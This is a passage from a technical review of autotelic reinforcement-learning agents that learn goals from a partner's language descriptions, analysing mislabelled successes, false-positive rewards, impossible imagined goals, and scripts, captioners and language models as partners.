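K is the set of known successes and A is everything the agent did. L₁ is the average penalty for low scores, L₀ is the average penalty for high scores, and η is the fraction of A that are successes. The second term estimates the penalty for accepting real failures. It takes the penalty for accepting anything in A, which wrongly includes the hidden successes, and subtracts the part due to successes, estimated from K.

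Suppose 20% of the agent's episodes are successes, and a good classifier gives every success a score of 0.95 and every failure 0.05. The penalty for high scores, −log(1 − score), is 3.00 for a success and 0.05 for a failure, which averages 0.64 over all episodes. The correction subtracts the part that comes from successes, 0.2 × 3.00 = 0.60, and leaves the 0.04 that comes from failures. The classifier is therefore not penalised for giving high scores to successes that no one labelled.

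The experiments covered three simulated tasks, with five runs each. Every method taught a figure to walk at near-expert level, and the correction made no difference there. It helped a robot arm lift an object, and helped more when the arm had to stack one cube on another. During the lifting task, the standard classifier gradually began rejecting expert demonstrations it hadn't trained on, while the corrected one kept accepting all of them.

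The method's main weakness is its sensitivity to η. When Xu and Denil set η too low, the classifier labeled everything a failure, and when they set it too high, it labeled everything a success. They found by trial and error that 0.5 worked best for lifting, and they say the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. η should also rise as the policy improves, though they kept it fixed. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same kind of loss and also fixes η at 0.5.

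An agent with a partner can estimate how often it achieves a goal. Xu and Denil's known successes come from an expert, so they don't show how often the agent itself succeeds. A partner describes the agent's own episodes, and Elkan and Noto show that the share of successes can be calculated from such data. Suppose the partner mentions a goal in 2% of episodes, and c, the chance that it mentions a goal the agent has achieved, is 0.4. The agent then achieves the goal in about 5% of episodes. A program could update this estimate as the policy improves, but it would still depend on the omissions being random.

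As an idea for future work, Xu and Denil also write out a loss for cases with some known successes, some known failures and many unknowns. An agent is in this situation when its partner gives one positive and one negative description per episode.

### Discarding suspicious failures

The third remedy needs no estimate of c. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained agents to move coloured blocks on a small grid according to instructions, such as placing a red circle directly above a blue square. Their system, AGILE, labels a fixed set of example states for each instruction as successes and the states the agent visits while pursuing the instruction as failures. Once the policy is fairly good, many of the states labelled as failures are actually successes, which makes the reward model worse and, in turn, the policy.

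AGILE therefore sorts the supposed failures by the reward model's score and discards the highest-scoring ones before training. Discarding the top 75% worked best, and the agent then succeeded in 99.5% of episodes over 990 instructions. When Bahdanau and colleagues discarded less, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

Near misses also score high, so the method discards them along with the hidden successes. For "grasp red cat", it would tend to discard episodes in which the agent held a blue cat. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that discarding too much may remove the failures that are most informative for the reward model, and they recommend tuning the share for each task. An agent like IMAGINE's could probably discard a much smaller share, since only 3% of the stored failures were mislabelled in the example of the goal achieved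 in 5% of episodes.

Discarding the examples with the highest scores removes hidden successes only if they score near the top, as they do when the partner's omissions are random. If the partner never mentions the corner when the agent is holding something, the hidden successes score low and stay in the data as failures, while the method discards correctly labeled borderline cases.

Omissions that follow a pattern are still a research problem in statistics. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) calls them particularly challenging. It says existing methods either estimate, for each example, the probability that a success gets a label, or rely on overly restrictive assumptions, and it proposes a more general assumption about how the labels arise. But if a person never mentions the corner when the agent is carrying something, the labels alone can't show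 whether this is a habit or part of what the person means by "top left". The program would have to ask, or get examples of failure from another source. ReWiND, the robot reward model, gets them by mismatching videos and instructions, which doesn't depend on what a person leaves out.

### Wrong descriptions

A partner who leaves out some descriptions may also give false ones. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why Colas and colleagues had relaxed two of their assumptions about the partner but not the assumption that its descriptions are always true. Their published paper leaves unreliable feedback to future work.

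Small error rates could matter a lot because failures are much more common than successes. Suppose the agent achieves a goal in 5% of episodes, and the partner reports every success but also wrongly reports success in 2% of the failed episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, the partner reports 50 real successes and 19 false ones, so more than a quarter of the stored successes are wrong. Resampling then repeats the real and false successes until together they fill a fifth of each batch. The three remedies for omissions don't catch these errors, because they all assume the partner's positive remarks are true.

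## When does the learned reward credit a goal that was not achieved?

The learned reward function can mark a failed goal as achieved even if every description is true. The risk is greatest for imagined goals, because IMAGINE's agent composes them itself and never receives labels for them. Some of these goals are impossible in Playground, so marking them as achieved is always wrong.

### Possible, impossible and meaningless goals

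The word swapping that turns "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree" also turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp". Because "grasp red cat" and "grasp any cat" make "red" and "any" interchangeable, it also turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing". The procedure does not check whether lamps can grow or whether a thing can have two colours.

Starting from all the goals the partner can describe, the procedure composes 136 new ones. The list that Colas and colleagues published breaks down as follows:

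| Kind of goal | Example | Number | When a correct reward function would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible, but never described | grow green tree | 56 | When a green tree has grown |
| Impossible | grow red lamp | 68 | Never |
| Meaningless | grasp red blue thing | 12 | Never |

The 56 possible goals are all the test goals except the eight about flowers. Of the 68 impossible goals, 56 are about growing furniture or supplies, and 12 combine zones, as in "go center top". The line between the categories is not always clear. Colas and colleagues count "go left top" as impossible, though most people would take it to mean "go top left".

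The paper reports the procedure's precision, the share of imagined goals that the agent can achieve, as 45%. But the agent can achieve 56 of the 136 imagined goals, which is 41%. Leaving out the 12 meaningless sentences would give 45%, though this calculation isn't described in the paper.

Once the agent starts imagining goals, it picks known and imagined goals equally often. If it picks evenly within each group, about 29% of its episodes aim at a goal it can't achieve.

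### Wasted practice and wrong practice

If the reward function correctly rejects every attempt at "grow red lamp", the agent wastes only some of that practice, because hindsight relabelling can turn an episode in which the agent carried water to a lamp into practice for "grasp any water".

If the reward function gives reward for a failed attempt, the policy learns the wrong behaviour. For example, if it treats "grow red lamp" as "grow anything red", the policy learns to feed red cats when its goal is to grow a lamp. This does little direct harm, since lamps can't grow. The error does more harm when the goal is achievable. If the reward function gives reward for "grow green tree" as soon as the water is close to the tree, the policy may learn to stop there and never water the tree.

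A policy trained on such a reward function tends to reach states that the function wrongly rewards, because they are often easier to reach than real successes. Suppose the discount factor is 0.98, watering the tree takes 25 steps, and getting the water close to it, which the function also rewards, takes 15. At the start of the episode, the discounted reward is 0.98²⁵ = 0.60 for watering the tree and 0.98¹⁵ = 0.74 for getting the water close, so training favours the mistake. The policy could end most of its episodes in wrongly rewarded states even if the function wrongly accepts only 1% of the states in a fixed test set.

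A false negative doesn't attract the policy the way a false positive does. If the reward function misses some successes, the policy moves towards the ones that are rewarded. For example, if the reward function recognizes "go top left" only when the gripper is empty, the agent will learn to drop things needlessly before going to the corner, but it will still get there. The agent fails to learn the goal only when the reward function misses nearly every success.

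The effect of errors also depends on whether they recur. Suppose a learned reward is wrong at random 9% of the time, whatever the agent does. A success then earns 0.91 on average and a failure 0.09, so success is still the better choice, and the errors mostly slow learning. But a trained network gives the same output for the same state every time, so the policy can find a state that the network wrongly rewards and keep returning to it.

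In some systems, a single error by the judge can replace a correct solution with a wrong one. The agent in the 2023 work by Colas and colleagues stores one sequence of actions for each goal, keeping the shortest that seems to have worked. If the judge wrongly accepts a four-step attempt, that attempt replaces a correct ten-step one.

### Why the partner's silence corrects only known goals

For a known goal, the partner's silence can correct the reward function's mistakes. Suppose the reward function accepts "grow red cat" when the agent is merely holding food beside a red cat. The policy learns to end episodes in that state. The partner then doesn't say "you grow red cat", so the agent stores the state as a failure, and the reward function trains on it at the next update, at most 1,200 episodes later. If the policy then finds another state that the reward function wrongly accepts, the agent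 stores that one as a failure too.

Imagined goals get no labels in the algorithm as Colas and colleagues describe it, so a reward error on a goal like "grow red lamp" can last until the end of training, unless labels for related goals happen to correct it.

The agent can't store failures for imagined goals too, because it doesn't know which goals are possible. The labels would be correct for "grow red lamp" but not for possible goals such as "grow green tree". A person could tell the agent that lamps don't grow, but the partner's language in Playground has no sentence for that.

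### What IMAGINE's agents did with impossible goals

Agents that imagined goals carried food and water to furniture more often than agents that didn't. Colas and colleagues count this as useful exploration because an agent that has seen animals grow has no reason to think that doors can't. They compare it to a child trying to feed a doll. An agent whose imagination produced only the test goals showed no such increase.

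We can learn little about the reward function's accuracy from this behaviour. The agents might have carried water to lamps because the policy generalized from animals or because the reward function wrongly rewarded them for it, and the number of deliveries would increase in both cases.

Colas and colleagues also tested a higher share of useless imagined goals by adding a random string of known words for every imagined goal outside the test set. This added 80 goals, for a total of 216, of which 56 (about 26%) are possible. The agents' success on held-out goals was then no longer significantly different from that of agents that never imagined goals. The agents that imagined goals also did less exploring of the interactions the partner describes, which Colas and colleagues attribute to time lost on meaningless goals.

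Lost time may not explain the whole effect. If half of an agent's episodes aim at imagined goals, the share of all episodes spent on possible imagined goals falls from about 21% to 13%. But an agent with perfect imagination, which spends 50% of its episodes on possible imagined goals, did no better than the ordinary agent with 21%. It would be odd for the drop from 21% to 13% to remove the entire gain when the drop from 50% to 21% removed none of it.

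The kind of sentence may matter more. "Grow red lamp" resembles known goals, so the reward function probably checks whether the lamp has become larger and correctly gives no reward for any attempt. A random string resembles no known goal, so the function may reward it arbitrarily, and the policy would then train on false rewards. One result counts against this explanation. An agent whose imagined goals were all random strings did about as well on held-out goals as an agent that imagined none, so random strings alone don't seem to do much damage.

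Random goals have hurt at least one other kind of agent. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) describes an agent that earns extra rewards for goals generated by a language model. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the agent did significantly worse when the language model generated goals without information about the agent's situation.

The IMAGINE paper doesn't report how often the reward function accepted impossible goals, and it gives only F1 scores for the function's errors, with no separate count of false positives. Impossible goals would make a convenient test for false positives because nobody would have to label the episodes. A program could run the reward function on stored episodes for all 80 impossible or meaningless goals, and every "achieved" verdict would be an error, apart from debatable cases like "go left top".

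Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, reported such a figure for a different system. A language model suggested goals in Crafter, and the agent earned a reward when a caption of what had just happened was similar enough to a suggestion. About 65% of the suggestions were sensible and achievable. Another 5%, such as "build a house", were impossible in the game, and none of these earned a reward. The captions came from the simulator's record of events, so a reward always required something similar to have happened. IMAGINE's reward function has no such record to check imagined goals against.

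### When failures far outnumber successes

A judge that is usually right can still be wrong in most of the cases where it says "achieved". In their 2023 paper, Colas and colleagues estimate that their language-model judge wrongly accepts 9% of failures and wrongly rejects 9% of successes. Suppose the agent achieves a goal in 5% of episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes:

- The agent achieves the goal in 50, and the judge accepts 45.5 of them on average.
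- It fails in 950, and the judge accepts 85.5 of them.

In total, the judge marks 131 episodes as achieved, but only 45.5 of them, about 35%, are real successes.

| Share of episodes in which the agent achieves the goal | Share of "achieved" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|
| 56% | 93% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0% (an impossible goal) | 0% |

The top row matches the sample of 56 successes and 44 failures on which people checked the judge. A sample with such a high share of successes makes a judge look much better than it would early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds.

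The 9% is also a rough estimate, since it rests on four mistakes out of 44 failures. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. In the 5% case, the judge's "achieved" verdicts would be right 57% of the time at the low end of that interval and 19% at the high end. For 90% of those verdicts to be right, the judge would have to accept only about one failure in 190.

IMAGINE's hindsight relabelling makes the problem worse because it searches for goals that the reward function accepts. Late in training, the agent has roughly 190 known goals and 136 imagined ones. Suppose a state fulfils six of these, and the reward function accepts all six but also wrongly accepts 1% of the others. It then accepts about three goals that the state doesn't fulfil, so about a third of the relabelled successes are false. If the errors are concentrated in the imagined goals, the partner's silence won't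 remove them.

### Do false positives harm learning more than false negatives?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested this directly. Their agents received a reward for completing a long task, plus extra rewards from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. The model scored how well the agent's behaviour matched written instructions for each stage of the task. They compared agents using two such reward models against an agent with no extra rewards and one rewarded for novelty.

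| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge (adventure game) | Minigrid (navigation) | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Vision-language model, judging the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Vision-language model, judging recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Vision-language models gave high scores to behaviour that didn't fulfil the instructions, including when Huang and colleagues reversed the recording of an attempt or put "do not" in front of the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. Agents with rewards from these models did worse than the agent with no extra reward, and the gap was clear in Minigrid and Crafter.

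Huang and colleagues compared the effects of missing and false rewards by altering a perfect reward model in two ways. One version left out some of the correct rewards. The other kept them all but added a small one-off reward of 0.1 at some places on the map. The false rewards hurt performance more than the missing ones.

Adding rewards to 10% of the map creates far more errors than removing 10% of the correct rewards, because a map has many more places than a task has stages. This makes the comparison somewhat uneven. But any agent that fails more often than it succeeds has the same imbalance, so the experiment may still reflect what happens in practice.

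Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, using a result by Cheng and colleagues (2021). The extra reward acts as an estimate h(s) of how promising each state is. Relying on this estimate can reduce the agent's final performance by at most

(1 − β)γ × { E_best[ Σ (βγ)^(t−1) (V*(s_t) − h(s_t)) ] + E_agent[ Σ γ^(t−1) (h(s_t) − Ṽ*(s_t)) ] }.

V* is the true value of a state under the best policy, Ṽ* is the best value available once the extra reward is included, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the agent relies more on the estimate. E_best averages over the states the best policy visits, and E_agent averages over the states the agent visits.

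Underestimates increase the E_best part, but at worst they leave the agent with no useful extra reward. Overestimates on the agent's own path increase the E_agent part, and training steers that path towards the states with the highest estimates. If the estimate is suitably pessimistic everywhere, the E_agent part can't be positive.

However, Huang and colleagues' agents also had a correct reward to learn from, whereas IMAGINE's agent has only the learned reward. If its reward function misses every success at a goal, the agent learns nothing about that goal from practice. False negatives should therefore harm IMAGINE's agent more than they harm the agents in this experiment. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks had very rare rewards and long sequences of steps, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. They say that rewarding partly correct behaviour may sometimes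 help an agent explore.

Their remedy is to make the reward harder to earn. The agent receives it only once per instruction, and only if the model's score exceeds a threshold q set from examples of real success. The reward is then

max(1[score ≥ q] − p, 0),

where 1[score ≥ q] is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of recent steps in which the model judged the instruction fulfilled. If the model claims that the agent is climbing a ladder in 60% of its steps, the reward for climbing the ladder falls to 0.4.

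With both changes, the score of the agent whose model judged the current frame rose from 12.4 to 37.5 in Minigrid and from 0.142 to 0.162 in Montezuma's Revenge, but fell from 9.4 to 8.0 in Crafter.

This would be hard to apply to IMAGINE. Setting the threshold requires examples of real success, which the agent doesn't have for imagined goals. Reducing the reward for frequent verdicts would catch a reward function that accepts "grow red lamp" everywhere, but it would also penalize goals the agent really does achieve often, such as "go left". The threshold also conflicts with the remedy for a forgetful partner, which is to lower the classifier's cut-off.

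### Would several reward functions catch the errors?

Colas and colleagues suggest a way to filter out meaningless goals, which they leave for future work. The agent would train several reward functions, run them all on the same stored episodes, and drop the goals on which their outputs disagree. The reward functions should agree on "grow green tree" because known goals determine its meaning, but they may disagree on "grasp red blue thing", which can be interpreted in different ways.

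Discarding goals on which the reward functions disagree might remove random strings, but it would probably keep impossible goals such as "Grow red lamp". That goal has a clear meaning, and if every reward function interprets it correctly, they all return "not achieved" for every episode and agree perfectly. They would return the same results for a possible goal that the agent hasn't yet achieved.

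Filtering out goals on which the reward functions disagree could also remove useful ones. IMAGINE's reward functions varied widely across training runs in how well they judged held-out goals, so they must have disagreed about some possible goals. The filter would drop those goals, and the agent could not practise them even if most of the reward functions judged them correctly.

The filter can also miss mistakes that the reward functions share. Reward functions with the same design and training data may all treat "grasp red blue thing" as "grasp something red or blue". Their outputs would then agree, and the goal would pass the filter.

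Overall agreement between two reward functions can also be misleading, because failures are so common. If each function accepts 2% of the episodes for some goal but they never accept the same ones, they still agree on 96% of the episodes. Agreement measured only on episodes that at least one of them accepts would be more informative, and in this example it is zero.

The same reward functions could also be combined so that the agent gets a reward only if all of them accept. Suppose there are three, each wrong 9% of the time, as in the base-rate example, and their errors are independent. All three would accept a failure only 0.07% of the time and a success 75% of the time. For a goal achieved in 5% of episodes, 98% of rewarded episodes would then be real successes, instead of 35% with one reward function. If all three always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 35%. The improvement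 depends on how different their errors are, which Colas and colleagues didn't measure.

### Impossible requests and newer models

IMAGINE's reward function returns "not achieved" both for goals the agent hasn't reached yet and for goals it can never reach. Several recent benchmarks test whether newer models can tell when a request is impossible or rests on a false assumption. They mostly test systems that act, plan or answer questions, so they are only indirectly relevant to agents that set their own goals.

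Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested vision-language models that plan a robot's actions. Their eight categories of bad instruction separate several things that IMAGINE's agent can't distinguish:

- The object is missing, as in "give me the rubber duck" when there is no duck.
- The action is physically impossible, as in putting a keyboard inside a cup.
- The request contradicts itself, as in handing over a block without touching it.
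- The request assumes something false, as in turning off a monitor that is already off.

The best model declined to act on only 39.0% of 6,069 such instructions. Better prompts raised one model's rate from 16.5% to 93.6%. But every instruction called for declining, so these rates don't show how often the same prompts would make a robot refuse a reasonable request.

An agent can fail at an impossible task without recognizing that it is impossible. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared eight robot-control models' attempts at tasks with deliberately false assumptions to their attempts at valid versions of the same tasks. The models completed the original goal 17.3 to 56.2 percentage points less often when the assumptions were false. But even when they failed, they often moved towards the original object and followed much the same path at first. Asking the models to check the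 assumptions didn't reliably help, and it made some of them worse at valid tasks. Similarly, IMAGINE's agent carrying water to a lamp pursues its goal and fails, and neither its policy nor its reward function detects that the goal is impossible.

A model that judges success may accept a false claim because it misperceives the scene or because it goes along with the question. In *Beyond Description*, Liu et al. (2025) asked models questions about physical actions, some of which contained false assumptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 517 answers that scored zero on one group of these questions. When Liu et al. warned it that a question might contain a false assumption, the number fell to 151. They attribute the 151 to misperceiving the scene and the other 366 to going along with the question. Wording the question to allow for the goal being impossible might therefore reduce the mistakes a judge makes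 by going along with it, but reducing mistakes about the scene requires better perception.

An agent that can declare a goal impossible may give up on goals it could reach. *VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow directions through buildings, pairs each instruction with a version that names an object that isn't there. For that version, the robot should report "not found", but only after searching for the object.

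The designers of a test can be wrong about what is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes software tasks meant to be infeasible because a tool they seemed to need had been removed. The best of nine models kept working on 23.5% of these tasks, often using two to five times as much text as it would have needed to stop early. But each model correctly completed between 223 and 678 of the supposedly infeasible tasks, presumably by routes the designers hadn't thought of. An autotelic agent that permanently deleted every goal it judged impossible could likewise lose reachable goals.

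## Who can play the partner: a script, a trained captioner or a language model?

A person would have to talk for up to 270 hours to describe every episode of a training run as long as IMAGINE's, so researchers usually use a program as the partner. The program can be a script that reads the simulator's records, a captioner trained to turn states into sentences, or a large pre-trained model that answers questions about what the agent did. The choice affects which mistakes reach the agent and which goals it can learn.

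### Scripts

The partners in LE2 and Playground are scripts. A script can have access to far more information than the agent. In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) placed an agent in a room from the 3D shooter game Doom and gave it instructions such as "Go to the green torch". The agent sees only the picture on the screen. The partner, which they call a teacher, reads the game's internal record of which object the agent reached, so it doesn't have to recognize objects from the picture.

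When an episode ends, the teacher searches a list of 56 training instructions for those that fit the object the agent reached. It picks one at random and stores the episode as a success at that instruction. It also picks an object the agent did not reach and stores the episode as a failure at an instruction describing that object.

The teacher therefore omits most true descriptions. An agent that reaches a tall blue torch may get "Go to the torch" but not "Go to the blue object". The omissions do no harm because the software stores labels only for the two sentences the teacher produces and infers nothing from those it omits. The agent also doesn't have to learn a reward function, since each sentence comes with its label.

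In a room with seven objects, the agent succeeded 80% of the time with this advice and 8% of the time without it, although Chan and colleagues ran each version only twice. Advice during only the first 1% of training frames was enough for the agent to learn comparably well. IMAGINE's agents also did better with a partner who came early than with one who came and went.

Chan and colleagues also varied what the script mentions. In a second world, a 9 × 9 grid, the agent has to reach a square of a given colour and avoid lava, which ends the episode. One version of the script described only the outcomes the designers wanted. Another also reported failures truthfully, as in "Reach red lava". With six lava squares on the grid, agents reached the right square 63% of the time with the first version and 80% with the second. When the partner also describes failures, the agent can learn to navigate by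 walking to red lava on purpose, and that skill helps it reach a red goal.

A script of this kind fills the social partner's role in the training loop, but its descriptions are just the designers' own success checks written as sentences. It makes no perceptual mistakes about the events on its list, but it can't describe anything else. Du and colleagues ran into this limit in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. One of their test tasks was to plant two saplings in a row, and no amount of practice with their scripted descriptions could have taught it, because the script had no way to describe a row.

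The checks can also be wrong. The script in Crafter counted an action as successful if the agent attempted it in front of the right object, so an agent could earn a reward for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe. Only about 1% of the rewarded goals involved this error, but further training would not have removed it.

In a simulator, a script takes almost no compute to run, and most of the work is in writing a rule for each goal. A real kitchen has no internal record of where the knife is, so a script there would first need a vision system to locate it, and that system's mistakes would lead to errors in the script's descriptions.

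### Captioners that learn from successes

A trained captioner needs examples instead of rules. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) takes the examples from the agent's own successes. The agent moves around a small room with ten objects, each with a type, colour, shade and size, and receives an instruction such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". The environment rewards it for picking up an object that fits the instruction.

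Each rewarded episode provides a final state and an instruction that the state fulfilled. A network learns from these pairs to generate an instruction for any final state. After 1,000 successes, the program starts running the network on the final state of each failed episode and stores the episode again as a success, paired with the generated instruction.

At that point the network produced the right instruction about 18% of the time. After five million steps it was right 78% of the time, and the agent did nearly as well as one with a script that always described its episodes correctly. The same agent without relabelling still succeeded only 10% of the time. As the policy improved, it produced more real successes for the captioner to learn from, and the captioner's better labels further improved the policy.

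Surprisingly, even such a poor captioner helps. Cideron and colleagues tested the effect of errors separately by randomly swapping each of the four attributes in a perfect script's sentences. When they swapped each attribute half of the time, only about 6% of the sentences (0.5⁴) were entirely right, but the agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect sentences.

Part of the explanation is that an agent can still learn from a partly wrong sentence. "Large light blue ball" is false of a small light blue ball, but the other three attributes are correct, and Cideron and colleagues calculate that 1.7 attributes are enough on average to single out an object. The errors were also random, so they tended to cancel out over many episodes, whereas a consistent error, such as always calling purple objects blue, would not. The agent also kept receiving correct rewards from the environment whenever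 it followed its instruction.

An autotelic agent doesn't have those rewards, because its environment doesn't confirm its successes. A captioner like this one can extend an existing reward signal but can't create one. A partner's descriptions could in principle replace the rewards, since they also pair states with sentences, and the captioner could then keep describing states after the partner had left.

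The captioner also can't produce instructions such as "Do not pick the red ball" or "Pick the red ball or the blue key", because it maps one state to one sentence. A single state in which the agent holds a blue key doesn't reveal that a red ball would also have met the goal. Cideron and colleagues suggest training on several episodes with the same goal at once, so that the network could find what they have in common. The network could, however, describe objects whose combination of attributes it had not seen in training.

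### Captioners that learn from people

Du and colleagues trained a captioner for Crafter on 847 captions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. The human captions were full sentences such as "You built a sword out of wood" and "You just stared at the sea." The captioner receives the images before and after an action, along with the changes in the agent's inventory and in nearby objects. It combines two pre-trained networks, one that encodes the images and one that writes the sentence, and training adjusts only the connection between them.

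Free sentences rarely match a goal word for word, so the program has to measure how close they are. It converts the caption c and the goal g into lists of numbers, E(c) and E(g), with a pre-trained sentence encoder, and computes

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) ÷ (‖E(c)‖ × ‖E(g)‖).

The cosine similarity Δ is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower when they don't. The agent receives Δ as its reward if Δ exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. Du and colleagues set T to 0.5 for human-style captions, lower than for the script's fixed phrases, because the wording of human-style captions varies more.

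Rewards can be wrong even when the caption is true. The agent missed 11% of its earned rewards on average, but it missed all of them for "chop grass". People had described the result of chopping grass, collecting a sapling, and their descriptions were not similar enough to "chop grass" to pass the threshold.

The opposite error was common when two achievements shared a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". For example, an agent that chopped a tree would usually earn the reward for "chop grass" as well. Unlike a fixed measure of similarity between sentences, a classifier trained on states, like IMAGINE's, can learn from examples that grass and trees differ.

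Training with this captioner lowered the agent's performance, though the agent still did relatively well over three runs. The program captioned only actions that the simulator had marked as successful, which made captioning easier by removing most of the failures that the captioner could have misjudged.

Colas and colleagues think the deeper problem is that the agent can earn rewards only for behaviour the captioner can describe, and whoever trains the captioner has to know roughly what the agent might do. Du and colleagues concede that in some environments building a captioner may take more work than collecting demonstrations or writing the reward by hand.

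### A vision-language model that names what the agent did

Pre-trained models can remove the need for these examples. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) used Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Their agent had already learned to lift things in a simulated 3D house from recordings of people. They had removed every recording that mentioned any of ten objects, so the agent could lift a plane, for example, but did not know the word "plane".

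They then had the agent lift something about 10,000 times, showed Flamingo the last image of each attempt and asked what the object was. Each answer became the new instruction for that attempt ("Lift a" plus the answer), and the agent trained to imitate its own attempts under these instructions. Finally, they asked it to lift each object by name.

| Source of the instructions | Share that contain the right name | Success at lifting the named object |
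|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | – | 7.1% |
| Flamingo, question only | 54.7% | 64.4% |
| Flamingo, with 32 example answers | 77.2% | 52.9% |
| The simulator's true record | 100% | 97.9% |

The agent trained on the more accurate labels performed worse. Without examples, Flamingo's wrong answers were mostly irrelevant and contained none of the ten names. After 32 examples, it nearly always answered with one of the ten names, and when the picture was unclear it guessed, often naming something in the background. An irrelevant instruction has little effect on what the agent learns about planes, but an episode with a car labeled "Lift a plane" wrongly teaches it to associate the word "plane" with a car.

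Precision, the share of right labels among those that name one of the ten objects, matters more than accuracy, the share of right labels overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one set of 100 labels has 55 right names, 5 wrong names and 40 irrelevant answers, and another has 77 right names and 23 wrong ones. The second set is more accurate (77% against 55%) but less precise (77% against 92%). Across 40 combinations of object and labelling method, Sumers and colleagues found that the effect of precision on success was about nine times as large as that of accuracy.

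This is separate evidence that false positives do more harm than missing rewards, as Huang and colleagues found with vision-language rewards in games. In both experiments, though, missing a success did little harm. Sumers and colleagues had thousands of attempts to spare, and each missed success wasted only one. Irrelevant answers would also do more harm to an autotelic agent, which would add "this is a raycasting object", one of Flamingo's actual answers, to its known goals and might spend episodes pursuing it.

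Changing the question changes what the model reports, without any new training data. When the researchers recoloured the objects and asked about colour, the model's answers taught the agent colour words, raising success from 18.4% to 80.6%. For the same attempts, its answers to the original question taught the agent names, raising success from 19.6% to 83.0%. A script would need a new rule for this, and a captioner would need new examples.

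Categories were harder for Flamingo to label. When asked whether an object was food or a toy, it often called food a toy, because rendered fruit looks like toy fruit. Agents trained on these answers chose the right category 60.8% of the time, up from 46.0% before training. Giving Flamingo three example images each of a carrot and a robot raised this to 73.3%, and adding a lemon and dice raised it to 82.8%. Flamingo could also sort the objects by the arbitrary tastes of an invented John Doe, who likes robots and lemons but hates cars and grapes, but the success rate was only 64.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

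### LMA3: one language model in every role

In LMA3, Colas and colleagues' 2023 agent, ChatGPT plays the partner and also sets many of the goals. The agent acts in a text-only kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It has 25 steps per episode and chooses among 30 to 50 possible actions at each step. The kitchen is the same at the start of every episode.

An episode runs as follows:

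1. The agent gets a goal. In the first episode it has none and acts at random. For the next 4,000 episodes it picks from the goals it has discovered. After that, ChatGPT reads the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached, and composes a new goal from two to four of them.
2. The agent replays the action sequences it has stored for those parts, sometimes cuts the last one short, and fills the remaining steps with random actions, favouring those it has rarely tried.
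3. ChatGPT reads the log of the episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one.
4. In a separate query, ChatGPT judges whether the agent achieved the goal it was pursuing, each part of that goal, and each goal on the list from step 3.
5. For every goal that passes, the agent stores the actions up to the step of success, unless it already has a shorter sequence.

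LMA3 therefore does not learn a reward function the way LE2 and IMAGINE do. It doesn't need to train a model on the descriptions to learn what the words mean, because ChatGPT can already interpret them, and the agent queries ChatGPT again after every episode. As in ACTRCE, LMA3 stores only successes, so if ChatGPT leaves out a goal the agent achieved, the agent loses a chance to learn from it but doesn't record a false failure.

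ChatGPT also has an easier task than Flamingo. A script handles perception by describing every action in the kitchen in words, such as "You slice the orange bell pepper", so ChatGPT only has to summarize and interpret. The examples in its prompts come from a very similar kitchen, with onions to roast and potatoes to slice.

### What LMA3 could express and what it missed

LMA3 recorded about 9,000 distinct goals in 10,000 episodes. Some would be awkward to script, such as "waste food", "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" and "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish". Because ChatGPT reads the log of the whole episode, it can also judge goals that depend on the order of events, which neither Du's captioner nor IMAGINE's reward function could do. One such goal is bringing an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher.

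For comparison, Colas and colleagues trained an agent with a script that covered 69 goals they had written, such as "slice the yellow potato" and "open the fridge", so the agent could never learn any others. They argue that IMAGINE's word swapping would have added nothing in this kitchen, because it would yield either nonsense such as "open the parsley" or goals already on the list.

The 9,000 goals are distinct sentences, however, not distinct skills, so "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two goals. The variety also depended on the prompt. When the researchers replaced 11 simple example descriptions with 11 more elaborate ones, the number of distinct goals rose sharply, and more of them combined several actions. So a person still influenced what the partner described, through 11 sentences instead of a list of rules. The kitchen setting also limited the variety, and nearly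 all the goals that ChatGPT composed from known parts were recipes of some kind.

The researchers also tested LMA3 on the 69 goals, which it had never been given. It mastered a large fraction of them on its own. The researchers then used their exact script to search the action sequences in the agent's memory for any that achieved one of the goals, without letting the agent take another step. Success rose to 0.98, so the agent had already achieved nearly all the goals, but ChatGPT had not always described it doing so.

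The prompt helps to explain why, because it asks for at most ten of the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals", and picking up some parsley is none of these. Like a person who reports only what seems noteworthy, the model systematically leaves out ordinary actions. IMAGINE would have wrongly counted these omissions as failures. Wording may also account for part of the gap, because the agent stores each action sequence under the sentence that described it, and a sequence stored under "wield the knife" may not turn up when someone asks for "pick up the knife".

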